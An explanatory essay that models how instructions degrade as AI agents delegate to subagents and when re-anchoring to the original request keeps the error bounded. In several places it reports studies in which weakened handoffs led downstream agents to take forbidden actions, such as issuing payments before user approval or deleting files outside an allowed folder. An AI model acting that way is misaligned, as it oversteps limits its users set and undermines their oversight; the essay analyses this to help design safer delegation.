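# When Does Re-anchoring to the Original Objective Keep Delegation Error Bounded?

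## What is delegation error, and what does re-anchoring mean?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions such as reading files, sending messages and running other software. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents. A person gives a request to one agent, the manager, which splits up the work and writes instructions for subagents, and these may do the same again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as covering the transfer of authority and responsibility, the boundaries of each role, and clarity of intent, as well as tasks. Delegation error is the gap between what the person asked for and what an agent further down is trying to do. Re-anchoring means narrowing that gap by going back to the original request instead of relying only on the latest instructions. The question is when such a partial correction, repeated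 at every level, stops the gap from growing as levels are added.

Take a company that pays its suppliers once a week. A user asks an agent to check the pending vendor payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anything odd, and prepare a batch for approval. No payment may go out until the user has approved it. (The example adapts a task that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, wrote to test whether agents keep to such limits.) On its way through three layers of agents, the request might change like this:

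| Layer | Brief that reaches it | Goal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manager | Check the pending vendor payments and prepare a batch. Issue nothing before the user approves. | present | present |
| 2, team lead | Check the vendor payments and get the batch ready for approval and release. | present | weakened |
| 3, worker | Finish the vendor payment batch. | present | absent |

The worker has a tool that issues payments, and using it now looks like part of finishing the job. No agent in the chain meant to override the user. Each brief plausibly shortens the one before and still describes the work correctly. The team lead's version mentions approval, but only as a stage the batch will pass through.

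The worker may have no way of noticing. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is forked from the current one, and only its final message goes back to its parent. A worker that starts fresh knows about the user's limit only if the brief mentions it or someone has arranged to pass along the original request.

### Terms

The *original objective*, or *source*, is what the person at the top asked for, including the limits they set. A *delegation chain* is a sequence of agents, each called a *layer*. A *handoff* is the step by which a task reaches a layer, so layer k is k handoffs below the person. Every handoff involves restating the task, though the first restatement may be only the first agent's own reading of the person's words.

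*Delegation error* at layer k, written e_k, is the distance between the objective that layer k pursues and the source. Suppose the user also wants a flag on every invoice that differs from its purchase order by more than $100. If the worker flags only differences above $130, then e_3 is $30. For a single quantity like this, it helps to keep the sign, so a threshold of $70 gives an error of −$30 and a distance of $30.

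Handoffs add two kinds of error. *Noise* is random, as when one manager words the threshold a little loosely and another a little strictly. Its standard deviation, σ, measures its usual size. *Bias*, written b, is error that every handoff adds in the same direction. One message can carry a strong bias in one respect and hardly any error in another. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in business workflows, 137 of 146 summaries erased a manager's hedge, the wording that marked a statement as uncertain, at the first handoff. The scope of the task drifted in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff.

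*Re-anchoring* means correcting a layer's objective by comparing it with the source. Comparing it with the brief from the layer above does not count, because that brief already contains the inherited error. A layer that copies its brief perfectly adds no noise or bias, but if it receives a threshold that is $40 too high, it passes on the same $40 error. *Correction strength*, written κ, is the fraction of the inherited error that a layer removes. With κ = 0.25 the $40 error becomes $30, with κ = 1 it becomes zero, and with κ = 0 it stays at $40.

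Something close to partial correction occurs in practice. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, had chains of three agents judge whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. All the agents read the same official evidence, and each agent after the first also received its predecessor's verdict. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the incoming verdict differed from the one the receiver reached on the evidence alone. In those handoffs, receivers moved an average of 24% of the way from the incoming verdict back to their evidence-only verdict.

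Receivers left the inherited verdict alone 58% of the time and went all the way back in 22% of cases, so summarizing their behavior as κ = 0.24 hides how uneven it was. They went back to their own reading of the evidence, which nobody at the top of the chain had asked for. A chain's *anchor* is the point its errors actually move toward. Whether the anchor coincides with the source is a separate question from how strong the pull is.

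### What a single distance leaves out

Treating an objective as a point makes calculation possible but discards a good deal of information. The payment request contains work to do and an act to avoid, and a single number for the whole request can look good because the work was preserved, even if the prohibition was lost. Instructions with similar wording can also have different effects. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "do not delete outside auth", a rule confining deletions to one folder of code, which turns into "clean up irrelevant files". Both instructions are about tidying, but the second invites deletions outside that folder.

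In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a requirement still appears in a handoff from whether it still restricts what the next agent may do. A distance measure combines the two. In one of their cases, the handoff mentions a missing security approval but only as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the file anyway. Their experiments also show that the handoffs that lose more of the restriction are not always the more dangerous ones. Repeated compression weakened or removed the restriction in 97.2% of handoffs, and a forbidden action followed in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the open approval for someone else to deal with weakened or removed the restriction less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions nearly twice as often, in 60.8%.

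A yes-or-no limit also cannot be partly corrected, because a worker is either forbidden to issue payments or not. For such a limit, it makes sense to read κ as the share of workers with the limit missing from their brief who recover it from the source. The ban on issuing payments and the $100 threshold therefore need to be treated separately.

Delegation error also deliberately leaves out whether the request was a good one. It measures only faithfulness to the request, so if the user forgot to forbid emails to vendors, a chain with zero error may still send them.

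### Chains without correction

For a limit that a handoff either keeps or loses, the simplest model is a survival curve. Suppose each handoff keeps the intent with probability 1−ε, independently of the others, and nothing brings a lost intent back. The intent then survives k handoffs with probability (1−ε)^k, and the share lost is

1 − (1−ε)^k.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with ε = 0.03, in which about 14% of the intent is lost after five handoffs and 26% after ten. By the same formula, about 9% is lost after three handoffs, and the loss first exceeds half at the 23rd. The 3% is an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

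The reasoning is much older than AI agents. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, described control in a firm as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He multiplied that fraction down the hierarchy, assuming nothing systematically compensated for the losses, and derived a limit on how large a firm could usefully grow. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used a curve of the same form for single agents on long tasks, assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task.

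A constant rate may be too simple. Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. If handoffs behaved the same way, which is a guess, a chain that had lost 14% by the fifth handoff would have lost nearly 6% at the first and about 21% by the tenth. These figures use Hamilton's typical shape parameter of 0.6, where 1 means a constant rate. The loss comes earlier and then slows down, but the total still approaches 100% as the chain gets longer.

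The $100 threshold calls for a different model. If each handoff adds an independent random slip with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then e_k is the sum of k slips. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of e_k is kσ² and its standard deviation is

σ√k.

This is a random walk. With σ = $10, the typical error is about $17 after three handoffs, $30 after nine and $100 after a hundred. The error grows slowly because slips partly cancel. For example, if the manager reads the threshold $10 too high and the team lead reads it $10 too low, the worker ends up with the right figure even though nobody checked it. But if a worker's brief leaves out a ban on issuing payments, a slip of wording is unlikely to restore it, and the survival formula allows for no recovery at all.

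Bias does not cancel either. If every handoff also loosens the threshold by $5, the average error after k handoffs is $5 × k. At the fourth handoff, the average error and the random spread are both $20, and after that the average error is larger. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that make a series of tool calls. Expected distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of steps T, while random deviations above that expectation are of order √T. However, the paper measures total distortion by adding up the distortion at each step, so a later error cannot cancel an earlier one.

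Both baselines assume that handoffs err independently, which is doubtful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that errors in practice are positively correlated across steps, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. For the survival curve, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when failures are positively associated, the true loss does not exceed the formula's value, because failures cluster in the same chains and leave more of the others untouched. For the random walk, positive correlation widens the spread, because slips tend to go in the same direction and cancel less. If every pair of slips has a correlation of 0.3, the spread after ten handoffs is about $61, against $32 under independence.

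### What "bounded" means

Delegation error is bounded if there is a single number B such that the root-mean-square of e_k, a measure of the error's typical size, never exceeds B at any depth. The definition uses the size of the error because the average signed error can stay at zero while individual chains drift further and further off. This happens in a random walk without bias, where chains that end too high offset chains that end too low. A share, such as the fraction of chains that have lost the payment ban, can never exceed 100%, so a ceiling of 100% tells us nothing. The useful test for a share is whether it levels off below 100%, and under the survival formula it does not.

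An error can therefore have a mathematical bound and still not be bounded in the sense used here. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* proves an upper bound that rises with the number of steps, which rules out exponential growth but not steady growth. Measurements at a single depth can't show whether error is bounded either. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared advertising copy with the technical report it came from, three handoffs earlier, and found medium to high drift in all five of its test groups. Researchers would need to test chains of several lengths to learn whether a fourth handoff would have added more drift or the drift had already levelled off.

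A bounded error can also be large. A chain with correction settles into a *stationary error*, a fixed distribution whose width depends on noise, bias and correction strength. That distribution may be wide or centered far from the source. Suppose the threshold is typically off by $80 in such a chain. The uncorrected random walk with σ = $10 takes 64 handoffs to reach a typical error that large, so in a three-layer chain the uncorrected error is much smaller, even though it is unbounded as the chain grows.

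A bound on the average error also allows rare large errors. If 999 chains in a thousand make no error and one is off by $100,000, the average error is $100, and it can stay at $100 however deep the chains go. A ceiling on the root-mean-square error limits such cases but doesn't rule them out. Suppose e_k follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $20 at every layer. The chance of being more than $60 off is then 0.27% at each layer, but a deeper chain has more layers where this can happen. Over twenty layers, treated as independent for simplicity, the chance of at least one such error is about 5%, and it keeps rising with depth even though the root-mean-square error at each layer stays bounded. Later layers may not be able to undo the effects of such an error. If layer 7 issues a payment, it stays issued even if layer 8 is back within a dollar of the source.

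## How does a partial correction at every layer bound the error?

A layer that removes a fixed fraction of its error removes more when the error is large. At a correction strength of 0.2, it removes $8 from a $40 error and $80 from a $400 error, while the next handoff adds about the same amount of new error in both cases. The error stops growing once it is large enough that each correction removes as much as each handoff adds. The first-order autoregressive model, a standard model for series in which each value depends on the one before, gives that size exactly.

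### The recursion

Take the $100 threshold for flagging invoices, and keep the sign of the error. Layer k takes up its brief with an error e_k. Before it delegates further, it compares its objective with the source and removes a fraction κ of the error, which leaves (1−κ)e_k. The next handoff then adds a bias b and a random slip ε_k with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The next layer therefore starts with

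e_{k+1} = (1−κ)e_k + b + ε_k.

The person at the top has no error, so e_0 = 0. Substituting each line into the next gives

e_1 = b + ε_0

e_2 = (1−κ)(b + ε_0) + b + ε_1

e_3 = (1−κ)²(b + ε_0) + (1−κ)(b + ε_1) + b + ε_2

and so on. Every old slip stays in the sum, but its weight shrinks by a factor of 1−κ at each further layer. In a random walk, by contrast, old slips keep their full weight.

The slips average zero, so the average error comes from the bias alone. It is b times the geometric series 1 + (1−κ) + (1−κ)² + …, which after k handoffs adds up to

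b × (1 − (1−κ)^k) / κ.

If the slips are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. This is another geometric series, with ratio (1−κ)². Since 1 − (1−κ)² equals κ(2−κ), the variance after k handoffs is

σ² × (1 − (1−κ)^{2k}) / (κ(2−κ)).

The powers of 1−κ die away if 1−κ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if κ lies between 0 and 2. The error then settles into a stationary distribution with

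mean b/κ and variance σ²/(κ(2−κ)).

The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* gives the same mean, δ/(1−φ), and variance, σ²/(1−φ²), in the usual notation, where φ is 1−κ and δ is the bias.

When κ is above 1, each layer overcorrects. At κ = 1.5, an error of +$40 becomes −$20, so it changes sign but shrinks. At κ = 2, it alternates between −$40 and +$40 and never shrinks. The spread is smallest at κ = 1, where each layer removes all the error it inherited and only the error from the latest handoff remains.

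### Worked numbers

The table sets σ = 1 and b = 0.3. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the error.

| Layers | Spread, κ = 0 | Spread, κ = 0.05 | Spread, κ = 0.2 | Average, κ = 0 | Average, κ = 0.05 | Average, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.57 | 1.66 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 3.13 | 1.67 | 9.00 | 4.71 | 1.50 |
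| 100 | 10.00 | 3.20 | 1.67 | 30.00 | 5.96 | 1.50 |

With κ = 0.2, the spread settles at 1.67 and the bias leaves a permanent offset of 1.5. With κ = 0.05, the spread settles at 3.2, and without correction it keeps rising. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for single agents, that the variance of an agent's loss can never fall as steps are added if its expected loss after each step equals its loss before it.

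In a three-layer chain, correction at κ = 0.05 lowers the spread only from 1.73 to 1.65. Weak correction would therefore be hard to distinguish from no correction in an experiment on chains this short, even though only the corrected chain's error stays bounded as layers are added.

The time the error takes to settle depends on its half-life, the number of layers after which half of an inherited error is left:

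ln(1/2) / ln(1−κ).

An error's half-life is 3.1 layers at κ = 0.2 and 13.5 layers at κ = 0.05. At κ = 0.2, a $10 slip by the manager contributes $8 one layer later, then $6.40, then $5.12. The variance approaches its limit twice as fast as the average does, because its distance from that limit shrinks by a factor of (1−κ)² per layer instead of 1−κ. A biased chain can therefore keep drifting after its spread has stopped widening.

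For the $100 threshold, with the earlier values of $10 for σ and $5 for b, and κ = 0.2, the average error settles at $25 and the spread at about $17, which gives a root-mean-square error of $30. An uncorrected chain exceeds $30 at its fifth handoff. The correction therefore removes much less than the whole error in a short chain, and at the bottom of a long chain the threshold applied to invoices is still about $125.

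Errors in neighbouring layers also resemble each other. In a settled chain, the errors of layers h steps apart have correlation (1−κ)^h. At κ = 0.2, this is 0.8 for a layer and its parent and about 0.11 for layers ten steps apart. So if a worker agrees with the team lead directly above it, that is only weak evidence that either has the threshold right.

A limit that a brief either contains or lacks follows nearly the same recursion. Let ε again be the chance that a handoff loses the ban on issuing payments, and κ the chance that a layer without the ban recovers it. If p_k is the share of chains in which the ban is missing at layer k, then

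p_{k+1} = (1−κ)p_k + ε(1−p_k),

which settles at ε/(κ+ε). With the earlier illustrative loss of 3% per handoff, the missing share levels off at 13% when κ = 0.2 and at 37.5% when κ = 0.05. But this counts only the chains that lack the ban at a given layer. The share of chains in which some layer, at some point, has worked without the ban still follows the survival curve toward 100%. If one unguarded layer is enough to send money, that larger share is the relevant one.

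### Weak correction makes bias the bigger problem

Halving κ doubles the offset b/κ but increases the spread by a smaller factor. When κ is small, κ(2−κ) is close to 2κ, so the spread is close to σ/√(2κ), and halving κ multiplies it by about √2. Reducing κ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the offset from 1.5 to 3 and the spread from 1.67 to 2.29. Reducing κ again to 0.05 raises them to 6 and 3.2.

The difference arises because random slips partly cancel before correction, while biased ones accumulate. The offset and the spread are equal at κ = 2b²/(σ²+b²), which is about 0.17 for b = 0.3 and σ = 1. Below this value of κ, bias accounts for the larger part of the error, even though the bias at any single handoff is less than a third of the size of a typical slip.

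In this example, at κ = 0.05, reducing bias helps more than reducing noise. Halving the bias lowers the root-mean-square error from 6.8 to 4.4, while halving the noise lowers it only to 6.2. In a long, weakly corrected chain, a manager whose briefs are a little unpredictable does less harm than one who always softens the same condition slightly.

### Checking before or after the handoff

In the recursion above, each layer checks its own understanding and then writes a brief, so the newest slip reaches the next layer untouched. The receiving layer could instead check the brief on arrival, before acting on it. The correction then applies to the new error as well:

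e_{k+1} = (1−κ)(e_k + b + ε_k).

The range of stable κ is the same, but the stationary variance falls by exactly σ², to (1−κ)²σ²/(κ(2−κ)), and the offset falls by exactly b. With κ = 0.2, the standard deviation falls from 1.67 to 1.33 and the offset from 1.5 to 1.2.

Both versions alternate slips and corrections, but they differ in whether a layer acts just before a correction or just after one. At κ = 0.05 the order hardly matters, with a spread of 3.20 when the layer acts before the correction and 3.04 when it acts after. At κ = 1 the order matters much more, because a perfect check on arrival leaves no error, while a perfect check before sending leaves the whole of the last slip. The order matters most for the worker at the bottom, which has tools to use and no layer below it to catch a mistake in its brief. These figures assume that the check itself adds no error.

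### The continuous version

Researchers often write the same idea in continuous time, as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Leonard Ornstein and George Uhlenbeck used it in 1930 to describe the velocity of a particle that friction slows and random collisions disturb. With x for the error and t for depth in the chain, the equation is

dx = −θx dt + σ dW.

The term −θx dt pulls the error toward zero in proportion to its size, and σ dW adds random noise at every instant. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the process as deterministic contraction combined with Brownian noise, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. The variance of the error settles at σ²/(2θ).

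Over one layer, the pull multiplies an inherited error by e^(−θ), so the two models remove old errors at the same rate if

1−κ = e^(−θ).

A correction strength of 0.2 corresponds to θ = 0.223. *Quantifying Link Stability in Ad Hoc Wireless Networks Subject to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Mobility* (2018) points out, for moving network nodes, that the multiplier e^(−θ) always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The continuous version therefore cannot represent overcorrection, or even a layer that removes all of its error.

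The two noise terms do not match exactly, because continuous noise arrives gradually and the pull removes some of it by the end of the layer. With σ = 1 in both models and κ = 0.2, the continuous spread is 1.50, between the 1.33 of a check on arrival and the 1.67 of a check before sending. σ must be 1.11 in the continuous equation to reproduce 1.67.

With the same σ in both models, the continuous version understates the spread of the original recursion by 2.5% at κ = 0.05, 10% at κ = 0.2 and 26% at κ = 0.5. It is a fair approximation when each layer removes a small part of the error and the chain is many layers deep. For three layers with strong checks, the discrete formula is easier and more accurate.

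*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the continuous model to an AI agent that drifts away from a set of behavioral rules during a session. It adds a constant upward push α to the drift. With a recovery rate γ, the average drift is then α/γ and the variance is σ²/(2γ). The paper's design rule is that γ should exceed α, which keeps the average below 1. But the drift score runs only from 0 to 1, so an agent can satisfy this rule and still spend the session close to the worst possible score. A useful target would put γ at several times α.

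### A published model of agent chains

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use a close relative of the recursion for agents that pass along a numerical state. Each agent applies a fixed rule to the state it receives and adds a random slip with mean zero. They call this an affine-noise model. Near the correct path, the error follows

e_t = L·e_{t−1} + η_t,

where η_t is the slip and L is the slope of the rule. L takes the place of 1−κ, and there is no bias term.

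The resemblance is only mathematical. A rule that multiplies a number by 0.75 shrinks any error in it by a quarter, whether or not the agent knows where the chain started. The agents in this study saw only the current state and the rules, so they could not re-anchor. Parks and Alharthi assume that L is at most 1 and conclude that the variance is at most σ²t, the value for a random walk. If L is below 1, their sum converges to σ²/(1−L²), the stationary variance derived above.

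The model was tested on a 12-step task using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, with 100 trials of each arrangement. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the other two arrangements, four agents proposed each update, and then either a judge decided it or the agents revised their proposals and voted. Averaging four proposals should halve the error if their errors are independent. The chain's total error was 1.77 times the total with a judge and 1.69 times the total with a vote.

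This is roughly what independent noise predicts, but other explanations are possible. The judge had the rules and the input and could work out its own answer, so some of the gain may come from checking. One branch of the task's rule multiplies the state by 1.25, which breaks the assumption that L is at most 1. The chain's error also averaged about 175 per step, well above the rule's cut-offs, which lie between 60 and 90, and a linear approximation is doubtful for errors that large.

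The results also don't show whether the chain's error was still growing at step 12. Parks and Alharthi report the sum of the errors over all steps, which keeps rising even if each new error is no larger than the last. The sum would grow in proportion to the number of steps T if the error had settled, and in proportion to T^{3/2} if the error followed a random walk. Distinguishing the two would require the error at each step.

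### Which assumptions the bound needs

Penn State's *Time Series Basics* makes the usual assumptions that the slips are independent of one another and of the current value of the series, and that they are normally distributed with mean zero and constant variance. The formulas for the mean and variance hold without normality, which affects only the shape of the stationary distribution. The other assumptions need closer examination, as do those of a constant κ and a single linear dimension.

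**Independent noise.** Correlation between slips widens the spread of the error but leaves it bounded. Suppose every pair of slips in a chain has a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier random-walk example. Each slip then behaves like the sum of a part shared by every handoff in the chain, with variance 0.3σ², and a fresh part with variance 0.7σ². The shared part acts as a bias specific to that chain and adds 0.3σ²/κ² to the error's variance. At κ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the total spread is 3.07, nearly double the 1.67 under independence. Without correction, the spread would be about 55 after 100 layers.

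In the worst case, every slip in a chain is identical and the spread is σ/κ, or 5 in this example. When κ is between 0 and 1, no pattern of correlation can produce a larger spread, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations.

The evidence on how strongly agents' errors correlate is mixed. In 18,000 two-agent handoffs, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of the same model failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. The second agent may sometimes have inherited a bad result from the first, but using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association, which suggests that copies also share weaknesses. Using a model from a different vendor brought no significant further reduction. These results are pass-or-fail, so they don't measure the correlation between error sizes. Under Parks and Alharthi's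 formula for correlated noise, the ratio of 1.77 implies a correlation of only about 0.09 in their arithmetic task (they report an upper limit of 0.06). Copies of a model may well make independent arithmetic slips and still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The second kind of error seems more relevant to delegation, so relying on the 1.67 would be unwise.

The bound still holds when κ varies between layers, as long as κ never falls below some positive minimum. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that repeatedly edit a shared memory. At step t, an edit removes at least a fraction γ_t of the expected error and adds at most ν_t. If γ_t is always at least some positive γ and ν_t is always at most ν, the long-run average error is at most ν/γ.

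This bound has the same form as b/κ because Chen and colleagues treat all new error as if it were bias. The quantity they track is never negative, so new errors cannot cancel old ones. For unbiased normal slips with σ = 1 and κ = 0.2, the same method gives a bound of 4 on the average size of the error, which is actually 1.3. Chen and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound is possible under their assumptions, because a process that adds ν every time reaches it. Their error measure cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ν is smaller than γ.

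Without a floor on κ, the error can grow without limit. Suppose κ is 1 at the first layer, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, as might happen if the source became harder to find at greater depth. Every layer still corrects something, and each old error eventually fades. But the variance of the total error grows in proportion to about a third of the depth, so the spread is 5.8 after 100 layers and keeps growing without limit. A floor is sufficient for a bound but not necessary, since the error can stay bounded even if some layers correct nothing, as long as others keep correcting.

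The formula assumes **the same σ at every layer**. If σ varies but stays below some maximum, using that maximum in the formula still gives a valid bound. If σ grows without limit as the chain deepens, so does the error. Noise that depends on the error already present is more dangerous, and it is plausible because a muddled brief may lead to larger misreadings. If the standard deviation of each new slip is c times the inherited error, the mean square error is multiplied at each layer by (1−κ)² + c². At κ = 0.2, this factor exceeds 1 once c passes 0.6, and the root-mean-square error then grows with depth even though the average signed error shrinks.

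**One linear dimension.** A real request has many parts, and an error in one can cause errors in another. Suppose the payment request also sets a cap on the size of each payment, and every dollar of error in the flagging threshold moves the next layer's cap by 50 cents. Suppose also that κ = 0.2 for both, and that each handoff adds a bias of $5 to the threshold and none to the cap. The threshold settles $25 off, as before. The cap settles $62.50 off, entirely because of the error in the threshold.

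With several quantities, a matrix Φ replaces 1−κ. Each entry gives the effect of an error in one quantity on the next layer's error in the same or another quantity. The lecture notes *Linear systems* show that the stationary mean becomes (I−Φ)⁻¹k, where I is the identity matrix and k is the list of biases. The errors stay bounded when the spectral radius of Φ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves a similar condition for errors that spread between the modules of an AI system. In the payment example, the spectral radius is 0.8, so both errors stay bounded.

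Correcting most parts of a request strongly does not protect a part that no layer corrects. If every layer checks the threshold and the cap but never the list of vendors, errors in the list accumulate as in a random walk, and the distance for the whole request is unbounded.

The linear model assumes that κ is the same for small and large errors and that no layer magnifies the error it inherits. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which models long reasoning by a single language model, treats magnification as typical of complex tasks, so noise grows geometrically with the number of steps. The limits above apply only if the correction outweighs that growth.

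## Does the bound survive when layers amplify errors or correction works only nearby?

A layer can make an inherited error worse without adding a new slip. Suppose a brief reaches the team lead with a flagging threshold of $140 instead of $100. The team lead may take the high figure as a sign that the user doesn't mind small discrepancies, and work with $150. The error has grown from $40 to $50, an amplification factor a of 1.25. Any correction now has to undo that $10 growth before it can bring the error below the inherited $40.

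### How much correction amplification demands

If each layer multiplies its inherited error by a and then removes a fraction κ of the result, the recursion becomes

e_{k+1} = a(1−κ)e_k + b + ε_k.

The product a(1−κ) replaces 1−κ, so the error stays bounded if the product lies between −1 and 1. Leaving overcorrection aside, a chain with a above 1 therefore needs

κ > 1 − 1/a.

For a = 1.25, the minimum κ is 0.2. With κ = 0.3, the $40 error grows to $50 and the correction reduces it to $35. With κ = 0.1 it ends at $45, and with κ = 0.2 it returns to $40, so the chain is a random walk even though every layer removes a fifth of the amplified error.

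The table uses a = 1.25, σ = 1 and b = 0.3.

| κ | a(1−κ) | Spread, 10 layers | Spread, 30 layers | Spread, long run | Average, 10 layers | Average, 30 layers | Average, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 5.99 | 66.4 | no limit | 5.39 | 79.8 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.48 | no limit | 3.00 | 9.00 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.9375 | 2.45 | 2.84 | 2.87 | 2.28 | 4.11 | 4.80 |
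| 0.3 | 0.875 | 1.99 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 2.40 |

At κ = 0.3, the amplified chain behaves like an unamplified chain with a correction strength of 0.125. Amplification raises the spread from 1.40 to 2.07 and the offset from 1.0 to 2.4.

The offset rises steeply as κ falls toward the minimum. With a bias of $5 per handoff, it is $40 at κ = 0.3, $80 at κ = 0.25 and $400 at κ = 0.21. A designer with only a rough estimate of a therefore needs a wide margin above the minimum. A correction strength of 0.3 no longer keeps the error bounded once a passes 1.43, and if layers double their errors, each has to remove more than half of the error.

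### Contraction

The recursion still assumes that the objective is a number and that each layer is a multiplication. Stefan Banach's 1922 contraction mapping theorem requires neither assumption, only a way to measure the distance between objectives.

Let f be the map that turns the objective a layer receives into the one it would pass on if it made no new slip. The map is a contraction if it brings any two objectives closer by at least a fixed factor c below 1. With c = 0.8, two briefs that are 10 apart come out at most 8 apart. Banach proved that such a map has exactly one fixed point, an objective that f returns unchanged, and that applying f again and again leads there from any start. (The space of objectives has to be complete, which means roughly that it has no gaps where a limit should be.)

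Real layers also slip. Write x_k for the objective of layer k and x* for the source, and suppose that f(x*) = x*. Suppose also that slips never move the next layer's objective more than D from f(x_k). The direct distance from x_{k+1} to the source is no longer than a detour through f(x_k), so

e_{k+1} ≤ |x_{k+1} − f(x_k)| + |f(x_k) − f(x*)| ≤ D + c·e_k.

Applying this layer after layer gives

e_k ≤ c^k e_0 + D(1 + c + c² + … + c^{k−1}).

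The geometric series never exceeds 1/(1−c), and the person at the top has no error, so the error never exceeds

D/(1−c).

With c = 0.8 and D = $20, no layer at any depth is more than $100 off. Like the bound from Chen and colleagues, this one is pessimistic, but it holds for every chain, not only on average, whatever pattern the slips follow. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, lets the disturbance depend on the current state as well as the step, so muddled briefs may cause larger slips as long as none exceeds D. Normally distributed slips have no cap, so for them the argument bounds only the average size of the error.

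In some chains, errors shrink only after a delay. For example, an error in the threshold may first spread to the payment cap. *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural-network controllers, covers this case with an overshoot factor β, the largest factor by which an error can grow before it fades. The bound becomes βD/(1−c), so β = 2 would raise the bound from $100 to $200.

Papers on language-model agents have begun to use such bounds, but the bounds are only as reliable as the evidence that the agents contract. *AOI* (2025) derives a long-run error of at most ε/(1−α) for a multi-agent system that compresses its memory, where ε is the language model's error per step. The proof assumes the contraction factor α.

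*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. Its agents hold numerical beliefs about an unknown quantity and update them after reading one another's messages. A simple mathematical model of the group gives weight λ to what an agent hears and 1−λ to its own starting belief. If the real agents depart from this rule by at most δ per round, the gap between agents and model never exceeds δ/(1−λ), where λ is the value for the least anchored agent. Liu and colleagues also construct a case without anchoring (λ = 1) in which the gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

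The bound was guaranteed to hold in these runs because δ is the largest departure found in the same run. The value of λ is more informative. Its median was 0.25 when prompts told agents to hold to their starting beliefs, which indicates a strong pull toward each agent's own starting belief. The bounded gap, however, is the distance from a model of the group, which may itself be wrong about the unknown quantity.

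### The original objective has to be a fixed point

The proof used f(x*) = x*, which means that a layer that receives the exact original request and makes no random slip passes it on unchanged. Contraction does not guarantee this. A layer that turns every brief into "process the payments in the usual way" contracts perfectly, with c = 0, because all inputs give the same output, but it drops the user's ban on issuing payments.

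If f moves the source, the chain settles around f's own fixed point p. The distance from p to the source satisfies

|p − x*| ≤ |f(p) − f(x*)| + |f(x*) − x*| ≤ c|p − x*| + |f(x*) − x*|,

and therefore

|p − x*| ≤ |f(x*) − x*|/(1−c).

Suppose a layer that receives a correct threshold of $100 tends to pass on $110. With c = 0.8, the chain may settle up to $50 from the source, and in the linear model it settles exactly $50 away. The distance is also at least |f(x*) − x*|/(1+c), about $5.60 here, so a layer that alters a correct brief always shifts the point where the chain settles.

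*Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) proves a continuous-time version that also allows for amplification. It starts from a system that contracts at rate c and adds a disturbance that can push states apart at a rate of up to d. If d is below c, the resting point moves by at most the size of the disturbance at the old resting point, divided by c − d. Amplification therefore slows the return to the resting point and lets the same disturbance move that point further from the source.

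### Bounded errors from an imperfect verifier

Eduardo Sontag introduced the idea of input-to-state stability to control theory in 1989. A system has this property if its error never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting error and fades with time. The second depends only on the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none. The contraction bound has this form, with c^k e_0 as the first term and D/(1−c) as the second.

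The definition covers disturbances from any source, including a language model's mistakes. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) propose applying it to a model that sets goals for a conventional controller. If the controller is input-to-state stable and the model's errors are limited, the long-run error should scale with the size of those errors and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan present this as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Their limit on the model's errors is also probabilistic and permits heavy tails, so very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and there may be no cap D on their size.

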